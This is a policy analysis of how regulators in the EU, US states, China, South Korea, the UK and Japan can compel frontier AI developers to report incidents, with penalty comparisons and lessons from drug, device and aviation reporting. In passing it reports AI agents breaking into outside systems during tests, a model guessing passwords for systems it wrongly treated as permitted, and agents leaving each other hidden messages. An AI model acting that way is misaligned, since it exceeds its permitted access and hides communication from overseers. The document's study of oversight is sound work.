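Since July 2026 the AI Office has also been able to inspect business premises. Under *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its officials can enter them, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The power covers AI systems that the office supervises directly, including products whose maker also developed the underlying model, but not models themselves. ChatGPT is probably one of the systems covered. The premises must be in the EU, however, so inspectors could enter OpenAI's Dublin office but not its San Francisco laboratory, where evidence about a training run is more likely to be.

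### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after it gained these powers. The date was almost certainly 24 August, which Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported them by 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which The Star quotes in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

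More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some had to answer questions about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. Others had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and supply the training data summaries they had not published. Mondaq applies the figure of 30 to the copyright group alone, but TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used it for both groups together. The number of companies that had to answer safety questions is therefore unknown and may be small. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

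The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, but a model provider would be unwise to rely on that title. For the AI systems covered by Article 75a, answering a simple request is voluntary, although a misleading answer can bring a fine. Article 91 has no voluntary version, so providers "shall supply the information requested", and refusal is itself an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

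The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen described the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in much the same words as the August requests on safety, so they were probably part of the same batch.

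Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them privately about the break-ins before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials didn't say whether either company had filed a formal serious-incident report.

### Whether the EU's powers reach testing

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the act, Brando Benifei, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express reports both views in *EU vows AI rules will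 protect Europeans. Will they?*

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data. OpenAI did not mean to test anything on Hugging Face, so this exception does not seem to help the Commission. Benifei's reading fits the text better for a prototype that no European customer could buy. The Commission has a stronger case if a model was already on sale, or if it asks about a company's general precautions for the models it does sell, as the requests on security and monitoring seem to do. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also finds legal experts doubtful about how far the powers extend.

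### The AI Office's staff

Estimates of the AI Office's size range from about 125 people, in The New Indian Express in October, to more than 140. Pisonero Hernández reported the higher figure earlier in the year in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Over 40 of those staff worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that will use the new powers, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

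If six companies each had two frontier models on the market, that would be three people per model. They would have to read a long report on that model at least every six months, follow up incidents and run their own tests. Christoph cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, can help. But panel members have other jobs, and their advice will not replace full-time staff who read logs.

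The AI Office also prefers to settle things by discussion. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when dialogue falls short. This saves staff time and may get faster answers, but it also means outsiders can't see what the office asked for or whether it got it.

American policy can also interfere with European supervision. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export order, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. A developer might face both a European demand for access to a model and an American ban on granting it.

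### The American states

Cal OES receives California's reports but has no power under SB 53 to demand a developer's logs, test a model or impose a penalty. Its usual work is preparing for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It has started to recruit specialists, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the *Trust but Verify* report with Singer, Bateman and others. Another co-writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI, which suggests there is competition for such specialists.

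Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53. General state law lets his office subpoena documents and testimony, so it can check a company's report once it has a reason to, but no official has to check companies' claims routinely. Singer and colleagues describe the law as letting government verify what companies claim, which is true when the office investigates, but they also conclude that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

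New York's office will look more like an ordinary regulator when it opens in January. Its income from developers' fees will protect it somewhat from budget cuts. Its parent department has supervised banks and insurers for years and has handled their reports of cyberattacks. That experience does not make the office's staff experts on AI models, and the act does not give them the right to test one. The state's attorney general brings the more serious cases to court.

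Illinois divides the work between its emergency agency and its Attorney General, who enforces the law. Neither will test models, so the state relies on private auditors.

### Power and expertise in the federal government

BIS has the strongest investigative powers of any American body in this field. Its investigators can subpoena records, make arrests and visit foreign buyers to check where an export ended up. These methods work best on physical goods. An inspector who visits a Malaysian data centre can count the chips there, but can't tell how many copies of a weights file have been sent elsewhere.

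Unlike BIS, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has no regulatory powers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency, and tests models under agreements with their developers. BIS and CAISI can divide the work if they communicate constantly, but a developer can't easily tell whether a BIS letter is based on a technical judgement or a political one.

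### China, South Korea, the UK and Japan

Of these regulators, only China's CAC routinely tests models before the public can use them. Its inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works, and to give technical help with the inspection. The CAC does not publish its test results or the number of staff who do this work, so it is hard to judge how thorough the checks are.

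South Korea's science ministry can demand documents and send officials into a company's premises if it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. The government promised at least a year without fines after the law took effect, and the strictest safety duties may not yet apply to any model, so the ministry's powers over frontier models are largely untested.

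The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, well over twice as many people as the AI Office's safety unit, but it has no statutory right to see a model. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but no such act is known to have passed. Voluntary access has worked reasonably well so far because developers value the institute's tests, though a company that expected a damaging result could decline to be tested.

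Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that directs businesses to try to cooperate with the government. Ministers can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice. The law has no penalties, so a company that ignored the advice would mostly risk its reputation.

### Who can safely blow the whistle

When a company leaves something out of a report, outsiders usually learn of it first from the company's employees, and often only from them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel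 and monthly updates on their reports.

That leaves out most employees, as well as contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" is a little strong, because an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. An engineer who learned that the company had lied in its transparency report could rely on that older law.

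The gap appears when the danger is real but nobody has broken the law. Suppose an engineer on a team that trained models had wanted to tell the state in May 2026 about agents leaving each other hidden messages. Cal OES later decided that even the attack that followed did not have to be reported, so the engineer might have had no violation to cite. Only a covered employee could have relied on the danger itself, and it is debatable whether this engineer would have been one.

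The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, in any EU language, from anyone with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and suppliers. Whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. They should hear within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what the AI Office has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

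Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. But according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, this protection covers only people whose contracts come under EU law. Most staff at the leading American laboratories work in California, so the tool offers them little beyond confidentiality.

### Audits and complaints

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an outside audit every year. An auditor with access to a company's records could notice that a test described in its framework never took place, even if no employee reported it. Readers could not learn this from the published documents.

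How much an audit finds depends on who sets its terms. The developer normally hires and pays the auditor, and an auditor who is too critical may lose the contract. METR and Redwood Research agreed to a narrow scope for their review of the Hugging Face attack. Their report was useful, but a regulator would have wanted to go back to the first signs in May. The Commission's outside experts will work for the Commission, which avoids this problem but requires officials to manage them. California's new laws on auditors do not require frontier developers to hire one.

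Complaints let regulators find problems with less work. The EU has a general complaints tool, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can report those breaches through a separate channel. A business attacked by an AI agent can use neither route for such a breach if it doesn't build on the agent's model. It can still write to the AI Office, but it lacks the formal right to complain that the AI Act gives companies that build on the model.

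Customers have reasons not to complain about a model provider, especially if they are small companies that depend on its model. Complainants must give their names, the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and the provider can see the file when it defends itself, as PPC Land notes.

### Victims, journalists and the companies themselves

No intrusion by a frontier model in 2026 is known to have become public through a legally required report. Victims, journalists and the developers themselves revealed the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. According to Soares, Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing passwords for systems it wrongly treated as permitted targets. Bot Mutiny also lists a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Lawsuits can reveal more than a regulator's questionnaire because an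 American court can order a company to hand over its internal records.

Victims and journalists tend to miss an intrusion that leaves no obvious trace, as most of Anthropic's did, because victims notice damage and journalists rely on what victims or employees tell them. They would also be of little use for discovering that a developer had hidden a bad test result.

Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against the documents it publishes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models in that class, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant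 the safeguards only for models that could also act by themselves over long periods.

Both readings are arguable, and OpenAI is largely responsible for the ambiguity because it wrote the text. If a court accepted a developer's later explanation of an unclear promise, the duty to follow a framework would not constrain developers very much. No court has considered the point, and the Attorney General did not say whether he would investigate.

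### Enforcement so far

No authority is known to have fined a developer, or won a judgment against one, under the new frontier laws in the EU or California. The Commission has sent requests but has not announced any model evaluation or formal proceedings. California's Attorney General is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack but has not sued. New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce until January. The strongest action against a frontier developer anywhere remains the BIS order to Anthropic, which was based on export law. China has acted against far more products than any other jurisdiction, mostly over content and missing filings.

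Four months is too short a time to call the EU's record a failure. Christoph compares the AI Act to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, within months of the main duties taking effect in 2023, and fined the company in December 2025. On the same timetable, the first fine under the AI Act would come in 2028. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year.

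Some campaigners think the Commission should move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Politics may matter as much as staffing, because most of the companies the AI Office supervises are American. When the Commission announced a fine against Google under another digital law that same month, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price".

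### The federal challenge to state laws

The American states face a more direct threat, because the federal government wants to get rid of many of their AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to achieve part of the ban's effect by executive order. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The list was to include laws that force developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution. A developer challenging SB 53 would most likely raise that objection.

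The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

Congress can override a state law, and so can a federal agency acting within powers that Congress has given it, but an executive order cannot. The FCC probably lacks such powers over AI developers, since its statute concerns communications networks. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to let the FCC block all state rules on net neutrality, partly because the agency had given up its own authority to regulate the subject.

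The task force could also argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all the farms were outside California. SB 53 also treats Californian and outside developers alike, which helps the state. The free-speech objection is stronger, but a developer could raise it without any executive order.

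The order has not stopped states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following year. The order may have had more effect on undecided states that did not want to risk their broadband funding.

Congress could settle which authorities hold these powers. The three main bills before it would leave stricter state laws in place, while Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of them. A federal reporting duty would help developers and the agencies that now receive separate reports of the same event. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, no American authority would have a general legal right to be told about a frontier model's failures.

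## Penalties and whether they are large enough to matter

The maximum fine for a frontier developer that withholds a safety report ranges from about $20,000 in South Korea to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU maximum is more than 70,000 times the South Korean one. But a company deciding whether to report will also consider how likely it is to get caught and what else it could lose.

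### The sanctions in each law

| Law | Maximum fine | Time in which a company earning $50 billion a year takes in that amount | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes | None in the penalty section |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 10 minutes; 32 minutes | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
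| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York | As in New York | As in New York |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 13 seconds | Orders to correct a breach or suspend a service |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure; 2 million yuan for others | 15 minutes; 3 minutes | Fines on managers; closure of a website or app |
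| US export law, civil | About $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, per violation | 4 minutes, or longer for a large transaction | Denial of export privileges |
| US export law, criminal | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

The EU's fine is based on the turnover of the whole corporate group, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*. The €15 million alternative is the higher figure for any group with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that. But Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. The European Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including under the Code of Practice. A provider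 can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can increase the fine as well as reduce it.

The cap on fines is based on turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only about 1% of its revenue at the time the Commission imposes it.

California and New York capped penalties at fixed amounts, then lowered the caps before their laws took effect. California's limit is $1 million under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). Legislators had reduced it from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's first version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act cut both figures by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE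 Act*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest" and said the governor had pushed for the reduction. The first version also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, but the penalty section in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* no longer includes that power.

In all three states, every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model, but had little revenue, could hide an incident without risking the $1 million penalty. The attorneys general might be able to use general laws against unlawful business practices, though these were not written for this purpose.

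In South Korea, a developer that fails to submit its safety results can be fined only if it then ignores an order to submit them. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine, and ignoring a corrective order is the only one that fits this case. The ministry would first have to notice that the results were missing. It can also order a suspension, according to Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. But The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the act has no criminal penalties, so the fine for ignoring either order is at most 30 million won. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* calls the framework "largely an empty shell". For frontier developers that is fair so far, particularly as the ministry is generally deferring fines during 2026.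 International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* mentions an exception to the deferral for serious social harm, such as loss of life.

In January 2026, China raised its maximum cybersecurity fine from 1 million to 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other companies, according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). An operator that fails to stop banned content, keep records of it or report it faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to China Daily. These fines are small for a large AI company. The rules on generative AI also let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a breach, which is probably a more serious threat.

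A company could owe more than the figures for American export law suggest, because each unlicensed export can be a separate violation. If BIS counted access by each of 1,000 foreign customers as one violation, the civil maximum would be at least $374 million. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law, but prosecutors must prove wilfulness in a criminal case.

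### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will report an incident if:

C < p × S

Here C is what reporting costs the company, p is the probability that an authority will catch and punish it if it doesn't report, and S is the sanction. Writing the report costs little. Most of C comes from what may follow, such as lost customers, a delayed release or months of extra safety work.

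Take a company with a turnover of $50 billion, and suppose that reporting an incident would cost it $50 million. The EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, so the company does better to report if the probability of punishment is above:

$50 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 3.3%

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. If reporting would cost a company $50 million, it would save $49 million by not reporting, even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum.

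The EU figure is optimistic because regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the company expected a fine of a tenth of the cap, or $150 million, the probability would have to be above 33%. The Commission's fine against X under the Digital Services Act was €120 million. A manager deciding this week also gives less weight to a fine that arrives years later.

California's penalty looks better for routine documents. A transparency report might cost $100,000 in staff time, so a $1 million fine is enough if the chance of getting caught without one is above 10%. That chance is close to 100%, because anybody can see on release day whether the developer has published the report. An embarrassing incident inside the company costs far more to report and is much harder for outsiders to detect. The penalty therefore works worst for the information the state is least likely to get any other way.

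### How many violations there are

A developer that hides one incident can violate several duties. It fails to report the incident, leaves it out of its next risk summary, breaks its own framework's rules on handling incidents, and states publicly that it follows the framework. If a court counted four violations, the maximum penalty would be $4 million in California. It would be $10 million each in New York and Illinois, provided that "subsequent" violations include later ones in the same case. The total of $24 million is still less than half the cost of reporting.

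At New York's rates, it would take 18 violations for the penalties to exceed $50 million, even if every violation were detected. Three violations would have been enough under the act's original rates.

If each day counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would pass $50 million in under two months. SB 53's penalty section contains no such rule, and a court would probably hesitate to add one, because the legislature included one in a neighbouring chapter. That chapter, on labelling AI-generated content, sets a penalty of $5,000 and makes each day a separate violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. A company that left its images unlabelled for a year could therefore owe $1.8 million, more than the maximum for failing to report one catastrophic incident. A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would introduce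 daily fines at federal level.

Legislators could also tie the penalty to the cost of training the model. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The violation would have had to cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, which would have deterred the example company if the probability of punishment was above 50%.

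### Losses that the statutes do not set

A developer caught hiding an incident may lose customers as well as paying a penalty. Suppose the example company would lose $200 million in sales if the public learned of the concealment. With California's $1 million fine, the total loss would be $201 million, and the company would be better off reporting if the chance of discovery were above about 25%. The fine barely changes that threshold. The legal duty may still matter, because customers and journalists are likely to judge a company more harshly for breaking the law than for withholding something it had no duty to disclose.

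Relying heavily on reputational damage to deter violations would be unwise. A business that has built its software around one model can't easily switch, and many customers will care more about price and quality than about a late report. A violation also won't harm a developer's reputation if nobody finds out about it.

Lawsuits could cost much more than state penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits for breaches of their acts. Wilson Sonsini points out that California's act has no such provision, although only the Attorney General can recover its penalties. In any of the three states, a company can still sue a developer for negligence if an AI agent damages its network, and proof that the developer had hidden an earlier incident would help the company's case. California also lets safety staff sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, so punishing an employee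 for reporting an incident may expose it in court.

Staff can also leave. Leading researchers can find another job quickly, and some chose their employer partly for its safety promises. The loss is hard to quantify, but losing a team that would take a year to replace could easily cost a developer more than $1 million.

Personal liability gives the person deciding whether to report something of their own to lose. The state laws fine only the developer. In China, managers directly responsible for the most serious cybersecurity failures can be fined between 200,000 and 1 million yuan (about $28,000 to $141,000), according to Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* (2026). Wilful violations of American export law can lead to prison. An executive willing to spend $1 million of the company's money to avoid bad publicity may be deterred by even a small chance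 of prison. However, personal liability can also lead managers to avoid learning about problems or to leave the reporting decision to somebody junior.

### Fines compared with suspension

A company with a turnover of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day. If an authority stopped all its sales, the lost revenue would exceed the EU's maximum fine after 11 days. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU and the Commission stopped only those, the loss would take about 55 days to exceed the fine. An 18-day order, as long as the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, would cost the company about $2.5 billion if all its revenue depended on the suspended models.

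These figures somewhat overstate the cost of suspension. A fine reduces profit by its full amount, while a suspended company saves some of the cost of running its models, and some customers will wait for the service to return. But customers who switch to a competitor may never come back.

The best example of how severe a suspension can be comes from export law. In 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE admitted to sending American technology to Iran and North Korea, and agreed to penalties of about $1.2 billion, part of it suspended. ZTE also told the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it had disciplined the employees involved, but BIS found that most of them had received their full bonuses. In April 2018 BIS barred ZTE from receiving American exports for seven years because of these false statements, not for new shipments. ZTE depended on American chips and announced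 within a month that its main operations had stopped. To get the order lifted that July, it paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. Similarly, California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise after it failed to disclose key facts about a crash, and the suspension hurt Cruise far more than its fines did. Honda, by contrast, paid $70 million for missing reports and could carry on selling cars.

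A threat of suspension is weaker if the authority is unlikely to carry it out. Stopping a widely used model also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. Officials and the developer both know this, so the developer may reasonably expect to keep operating after all but the worst breaches. A $100 million fine may deter developers more than the threat of a shutdown if the regulator is willing to impose only the fine.

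Suspension makes most sense when the model is still dangerous, or when the authority can no longer believe what the developer tells it. Suspending a model over a late report about a problem the developer has already fixed would hurt customers for little benefit. Regulators could also use narrower orders, such as barring a developer from releasing its next model until it supplies the missing records. This would cost the developer a great deal without taking anything away from existing users.

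### How punishment can discourage reporting

Larger penalties don't always produce more reports. Suppose an incident reveals that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, which is itself a breach. The developer pays a fine of E for the breach if it reports. If it stays silent, it pays only if caught, but then it also pays an extra penalty of K for the concealment. It will report if:

E < p × (E + K)

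Rearranging gives the extra penalty that is needed:

K > E × (1 − p) ÷ p

If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the extra penalty for concealment has to be larger than the fine for the breach to deter concealment. If the chance is 10%, it has to be more than nine times as large. Raising the fine for the breach without raising the penalty for concealment therefore makes concealment more attractive, even though the law looks tougher.

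This could become a problem in the EU. If reporting an incident would lead the Commission to fine a provider $500 million for poor safeguards, and the provider thought it had a 10% chance of being caught if it hid the incident, the extra penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $4.5 billion to deter the provider, which is three times the example company's cap. The AI Act at least sets the same cap for misleading the Commission as for breaching the main duties. By contrast, EU competition law allows fines of 10% of turnover for a cartel but only 1% for misleading investigators, and the equivalent caps in the Digital Services Act are 6% and 1%.

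The American state laws mostly avoid this problem because they punish a company for failing to report an incident, lying about it, or breaking its own framework, not for the incident itself. A report may still show that the company broke its framework, but the penalty is small. A developer in California has more reason to fear what other government bodies will do with the report, since Cal OES can pass it to them. Illinois's law expressly allows its officials to send incident reports to the federal government, according to the Illinois General Assembly. A company that has seen BIS shut down a competitor's models by letter might well hesitate to describe a serious loss of control.

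Heavy penalties for concealment also give developers more reason not to look for incidents. The EU's negligence test gives some protection against this, since the Commission could argue that a careful provider would have checked its logs.

### Leniency for prompt reports

The most direct remedy is to reduce the fine for a company that quickly reports its own breach. In the EU example, a 90% discount would reduce the provider's fine to $50 million, the same as its expected fine for staying silent. Even a small additional penalty for concealment would then make reporting cheaper.

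BIS already uses penalties to encourage companies to disclose export violations. Under its guidelines, voluntary disclosure can halve the starting point for a serious penalty, and since 2024, deliberately not disclosing a significant violation has been a reason for a larger one. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents take a similar approach. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none, but it faces a heavier one if late reporting, false reporting or concealment led to major harm. The amended Cybersecurity Law adds what Haynes Boone calls a "safe harbor mechanism" to encourage companies to prevent harm themselves.

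The EU AI Act does not make clear whether providers of general-purpose models can reduce a fine by reporting their own infringements. Article 99, which covers fines for other AI systems, requires authorities to consider whether the company reported the infringement itself. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, does not list this factor. The Commission could still treat a prompt report as evidence that a breach was less serious, but a provider's lawyers can't promise their client a lower fine on that basis. Published guidance with a fixed range of reductions would be more useful to a company deciding whether to report.

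EU competition law offers a stronger incentive to report. The first member of a cartel to come forward can avoid its whole fine, while those that follow can get smaller reductions. This works partly because several companies know about the cartel and each worries that another will report it first. An AI developer may be the only company that knows about an incident on its own servers, so it has less reason to report quickly. Authorities could give it some reason by waiving the whole fine only if it reports before an employee, a victim or an outside tester does.

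Leniency for developers that report their own failures should also have limits. A developer that deliberately removed a safeguard shouldn't escape punishment by reporting it afterwards, and one that reports the same failure every few months shouldn't keep getting reduced penalties. Even after a developer reports a dangerous model, regulators should be able to order it fixed or withdrawn, and victims should be able to claim compensation. These limits make reporting somewhat less attractive, but without them a company could treat reporting a failure as permission to let it continue.

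California's current law gives the state little room to reward developers for reporting their own breaches, because the most it could waive is $1 million per violation. To offer more, it would first have to raise the penalty for concealment, perhaps to a share of revenue, and could leave the penalty for a promptly reported breach of a framework unchanged. It could also promise not to use an incident report as the only evidence for a penalty. The state would lose little by this if it would not otherwise have learned of the incident.

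## Evidence from medicine, aviation and cars

Frontier AI laws are too new to show what share of incidents developers report. But governments have collected reports of drug reactions, flying errors and car defects for decades, and researchers and auditors have compared some of those reports with what happened.

### How often doctors report drug reactions

When a patient reacts badly to a medicine, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist can report it to the national regulator. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir published the best-known review of how often such reactions go unreported. They looked for studies that had found drug reactions another way, such as by closely monitoring hospital patients, and had then checked how many were reported to the regulator. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises the results. The 37 studies, from 12 countries,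 gave 43 estimates, and in the median estimate 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

That range makes report counts hard to interpret. If 82% of reactions go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 reactions, but if 98% do, they represent 5,000. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, much faster than the number of prescriptions. This may be because medicines became more dangerous or because doctors became more willing to report reactions.

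Reporting rates vary widely between studies, even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare and often fatal reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the cases of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Evidently a reaction's severity isn't enough to ensure that it is reported, and local habits seem to matter a great deal.

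Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a drug reaction. A frontier developer with a legal department does not have that excuse, so the 94% figure is not a forecast for AI. But doctors may also fail to report because they are unsure whether the drug caused the symptoms, and an AI developer can be similarly unsure whether an event meets the legal definition.

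### Medical devices and the manufacturer's duty

Medical device makers are a closer comparison, because the law requires them to report incidents. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* gives the American deadline as 30 calendar days for deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. The EU allows two days for a serious threat to public health, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for AI uses the same three periods for broadly similar levels of harm.

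American reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must contribute, while patients and clinicians may choose to. The database is incomplete despite this legal duty. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that its descriptions can be inaccurate, and that under-reporting makes it impossible to work out how common any type of event is.

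Reports can also arrive in bursts long after a device goes on sale. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, examined MAUDE reports on Essure, a sterilisation implant introduced in 2002, and found 4,994 eligible reports from the first ten months of 2018. By then thousands of women were suing the manufacturer, Bayer. The number therefore probably reflects publicity and litigation as well as injuries, and is not evidence that the implant had become more dangerous.

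A manufacturer can also file the required reports and still mislead the regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey (2021), *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way six weeks earlier (Connell (2011), *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). United had told its own pilots about the misunderstanding, but nobody had told TWA's pilots.

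The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following May. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who reported a mistake to it was taking a risk. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had "no regulatory or enforcement role" (*Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*), to run the system. NASA began taking reports in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for most of the system.

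NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report errors and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Two analysts, recruited from the same professions, screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the slip with the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original report.

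The reporter gets limited immunity in return. The FAA will not fine the person or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

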